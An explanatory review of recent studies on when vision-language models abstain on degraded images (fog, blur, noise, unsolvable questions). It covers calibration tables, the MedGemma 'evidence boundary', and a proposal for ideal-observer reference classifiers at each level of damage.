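Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, directly counts the correct answers a model loses by abstaining. The test consists of multiple-choice questions about images, about half of which were made unsolvable, for example by removing the right option or attaching an unrelated image. Zhang trained a simple classifier to replace a small vision-language model's answer with "none of the above" when the question looked unsolvable. The model should abstain on the questions that were made unsolvable, and a loss is an answer the model had right before the classifier replaced it.

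| Setting | Correct abstentions on 5,052 unsolvable questions | Right answers lost on 5,626 solvable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 54.6% | – |
| No losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% | 0 |
| Losses of up to 0.5% allowed in calibration | 74.1% | 8 |
| Classifier's default | 92.2% | 298 |

Compared with the 0.5% setting, the default avoids about 915 more wrong answers and loses 290 more right ones, so it is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.32. If only 1% of questions were unsolvable, it would avoid about 10 more wrong answers for the same 290 losses, and would be better only if the penalty were above about 28. A fixed limit on lost answers does not depend on the share of unsolvable questions or the penalty.

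### Fog measured in metres

The unsolvable questions in these tests are all or nothing, whereas blur and fog remove information gradually. In October 2026, Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small vision-language models to name the object inside a red box, with four options. They estimated the distance to every part of the scene and applied the standard formula for fog:

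brightness in fog = t · original brightness + (1 − t) · fog brightness

t = e^(−3.912 · distance / V)

V is the visibility, the distance at which fog leaves 2% of the original contrast. The researchers lowered it in eight steps from 250 m to 1.95 m. At each step they recorded the model's answer, the probability it gave that answer, the confidence it stated in words, and whether it chose an extra option to abstain. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B with two wordings of that option.

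| Visibility | Accuracy | Probability given to its answer | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| 31 m | 92% | 97% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 93% | 64% |

Four of the five models stayed confident after their accuracy had collapsed. To measure the delay, Fauzan and Surya divide the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance by the visibility at which confidence has done so. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy was halfway down at 12.1 m, but its confidence, measured as the probability it gave its answers, was still above halfway at 1.95 m, where the test stopped. Its ratio is at least 12.1 / 1.95 = 6.2, and the other three confident models had higher minimums. All four stayed above halfway even on a plain grey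 image, so testing in thicker fog would probably have raised these minimums without any change in the models.

A model that is right 25% of the time should not give its answers an 81% probability of being correct, regardless of what the fog hides.

The wording of the abstain option mattered most for Qwen3-VL-2B. In a similar underwater test, it never chose "I don't know" on more than 30% of questions. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, by contrast, called 96% of the clear photographs too unclear, although it named 85% of the objects correctly when it had to answer. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object was a dog, the four confident models answered "no" nearly every time in thick fog rather than abstaining.

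The standard in this study is the model's own accuracy, since abstention counts as well timed if it rises as accuracy falls. The study did not compare the model with humans. Fauzan and Surya also conclude that no visual information is left at 1.95 m, because accuracy there is the same as on a blank image. That doesn't follow, since a model can also score at chance by reading a usable image badly.

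The images themselves provide a better argument. The fog formula alone loses no information, because anyone who knew the distances and the exact brightness values could undo it. The software loses information when it rounds each colour to one of 256 levels. With the fog brightness used in the study, black and white round to the same level once t falls below about 0.006, which happens at about 1.3 times the visibility. At a visibility of 1.95 m, everything more than about 2.6 m away becomes one flat colour. The typical scene has a median depth of 13.8 m, so the researchers' conclusion is probably right for most objects.

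At 15.6 m it would be wrong. An object 13.8 m away still has five distinct levels between black and white, which may be enough to name many objects, but the models were right only 54% to 74% of the time. Some of their errors and abstentions there were probably avoidable.

ImageNet-C, a widely used robustness test made of distorted images, covers none of this range. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its five fog levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 m. The five models lost almost no accuracy at any of those levels.

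### A boundary set by the model's own collapse

Another October 2026 study, *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, uses the model's decline as the official dividing line. Hao and Floresca selected medical images that MedGemma, a small medical model, had classified correctly and confidently. They added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. The model could also abstain at every step.

Their "evidence boundary" is the first step at which the share of confident right answers is no higher than the score of a program that always gives the same answer. They call any answer at this boundary, right or wrong, a "mirage". The table shows what MedGemma did there.

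| Images | Damage | Answered | Right | Wrong | Answered with the options in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Noise | 64.8% | 27.0% | 37.9% | 100.0% |
| Retinas | Blur | 16.0% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 83.2% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 100.0% | 36.4% | 63.6% | 93.1% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 100.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 85.5% |
| Radiology scans | Noise | 84.4% | 67.2% | 17.2% | 83.6% |
| Radiology scans | Blur | 86.7% | 67.2% | 19.5% | 78.9% |

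The share of answers ranges from 16.0% to 100.0%, but much of that range comes from the method. Listing the options in reverse order raised the lowest figure to 83.2%, and changing the reference program instead raised it to 71.9%. For the second change, Hao and Floresca calculated the program's score from all the retinal images MedGemma had classified correctly and confidently, rather than from the balanced sample, and the boundary came earlier.

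Hao and Floresca warn that the boundary does not show that the visual evidence has disappeared or that an answer is independent of it. In the radiology results, for example, about 80% of the answers given on noisy scans at the boundary were right. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, they score 67.2 − 3 × 17.2 = 15.6 points per hundred cases, which is better than always abstaining. MedGemma would probably do worse on new questions, because the researchers chose only cases it had got right at the start, which favours questions that are easy to guess. Even with a black image, it was right on 63.3% of the radiology cases.

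For skin lesions, most of MedGemma's answers at the boundary were wrong, so it would have scored higher there by always abstaining if the penalty for a wrong answer were above about 0.6. But the boundary for noise comes at only the third of 14 steps. If a classifier trained on noisy images could still identify the lesions at that step, the developer should improve how well MedGemma reads the images. If nothing could identify them, MedGemma would need to learn to abstain.

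### Predicting a decline before it happens

A model could also avoid bad answers by predicting which images it will get wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, the November 2026 study in which most models overestimated the harm from blur, tests this ability. The researchers showed each model three example questions at one level of damage and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They compared the predicted loss of accuracy with the actual loss under blur, noise, compression, hidden areas and low resolution.

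The average loss of the other models was nearly always a better guide to a model's loss than the model's own prediction. For blur, noise and hidden areas, this was true of all 25 open models tested. GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were 2 points further off than that average and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 3 points further off, compared with 15 points for the open models.

The probability a model assigned to its answers as it produced them was more informative. At lower resolutions, it reflected accuracy losses specific to that model, which other models' probabilities did not capture. A developer could use this to decide when a model should abstain, but only relative to the model's current abilities. Even if a model perfectly predicts that its accuracy will fall to chance, the cause may be its own poor vision rather than a lack of information in the image.

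Comparing models can sometimes show whether errors were avoidable. On photographs with many objects to count, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far more accurate than the rest, which means that many of the other models' errors were avoidable. At the lowest resolution, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell to the level of the open models, losing a lead of about 20 points. This suggests that little information remains in the images, but all the models could be missing the same information.

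### A reference at every level of damage

Current tests lack an estimate of the optimum at each step. For the fog study, a tester could add the same fog to other labelled photographs and train a classifier for each visibility level, much as researchers train networks to stand in for ideal observers. The tester would then run the classifiers on the same questions about the same 1,000 pictures. The table uses invented classifier accuracies to show how to interpret a vision-language model's chance-level accuracy.

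| Classifier's accuracy | Model's accuracy when it must answer | Model usually abstains? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | Yes | Decides sensibly but reads the image badly |
| 90% | 25% | No | Reads the image badly and is overconfident |
| 25% | 25% | Yes | Probably right to abstain |
| 25% | 25% | No | Overconfident, whatever the image contains |

The third row includes "probably" because a trained classifier gives only a lower limit on the optimum. For distant objects, the rounding calculation could resolve this uncertainty.

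Average accuracy isn't enough to mark individual abstentions. If the classifier is right on 62.5% of the pictures at some level, half of them might be clear and the other half guesswork, or it might have a 62.5% chance of being right on each one. With a penalty of 3, an ideal observer would answer half of the questions in the first case and none in the second. The tester therefore needs a well-calibrated probability for each picture.

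A classifier trained on this fog and these objects would also have an advantage over a general model not trained on either. Training the general model on the same examples would show how much of the difference between them comes from this advantage.

A constructed task would avoid most of these problems. The tester could draw one of four objects at a known distance, add fog and a known amount of camera noise, and calculate the exact probability of each object, as Tjan and colleagues did with cones and pyramids. This would show which abstentions were avoidable on those pictures, but not how often the model abstains needlessly on real photographs. For text, the ProbabilityBench memos already have exact probabilities with facts withheld, so a tester would only have to add an abstain option and a stated penalty.
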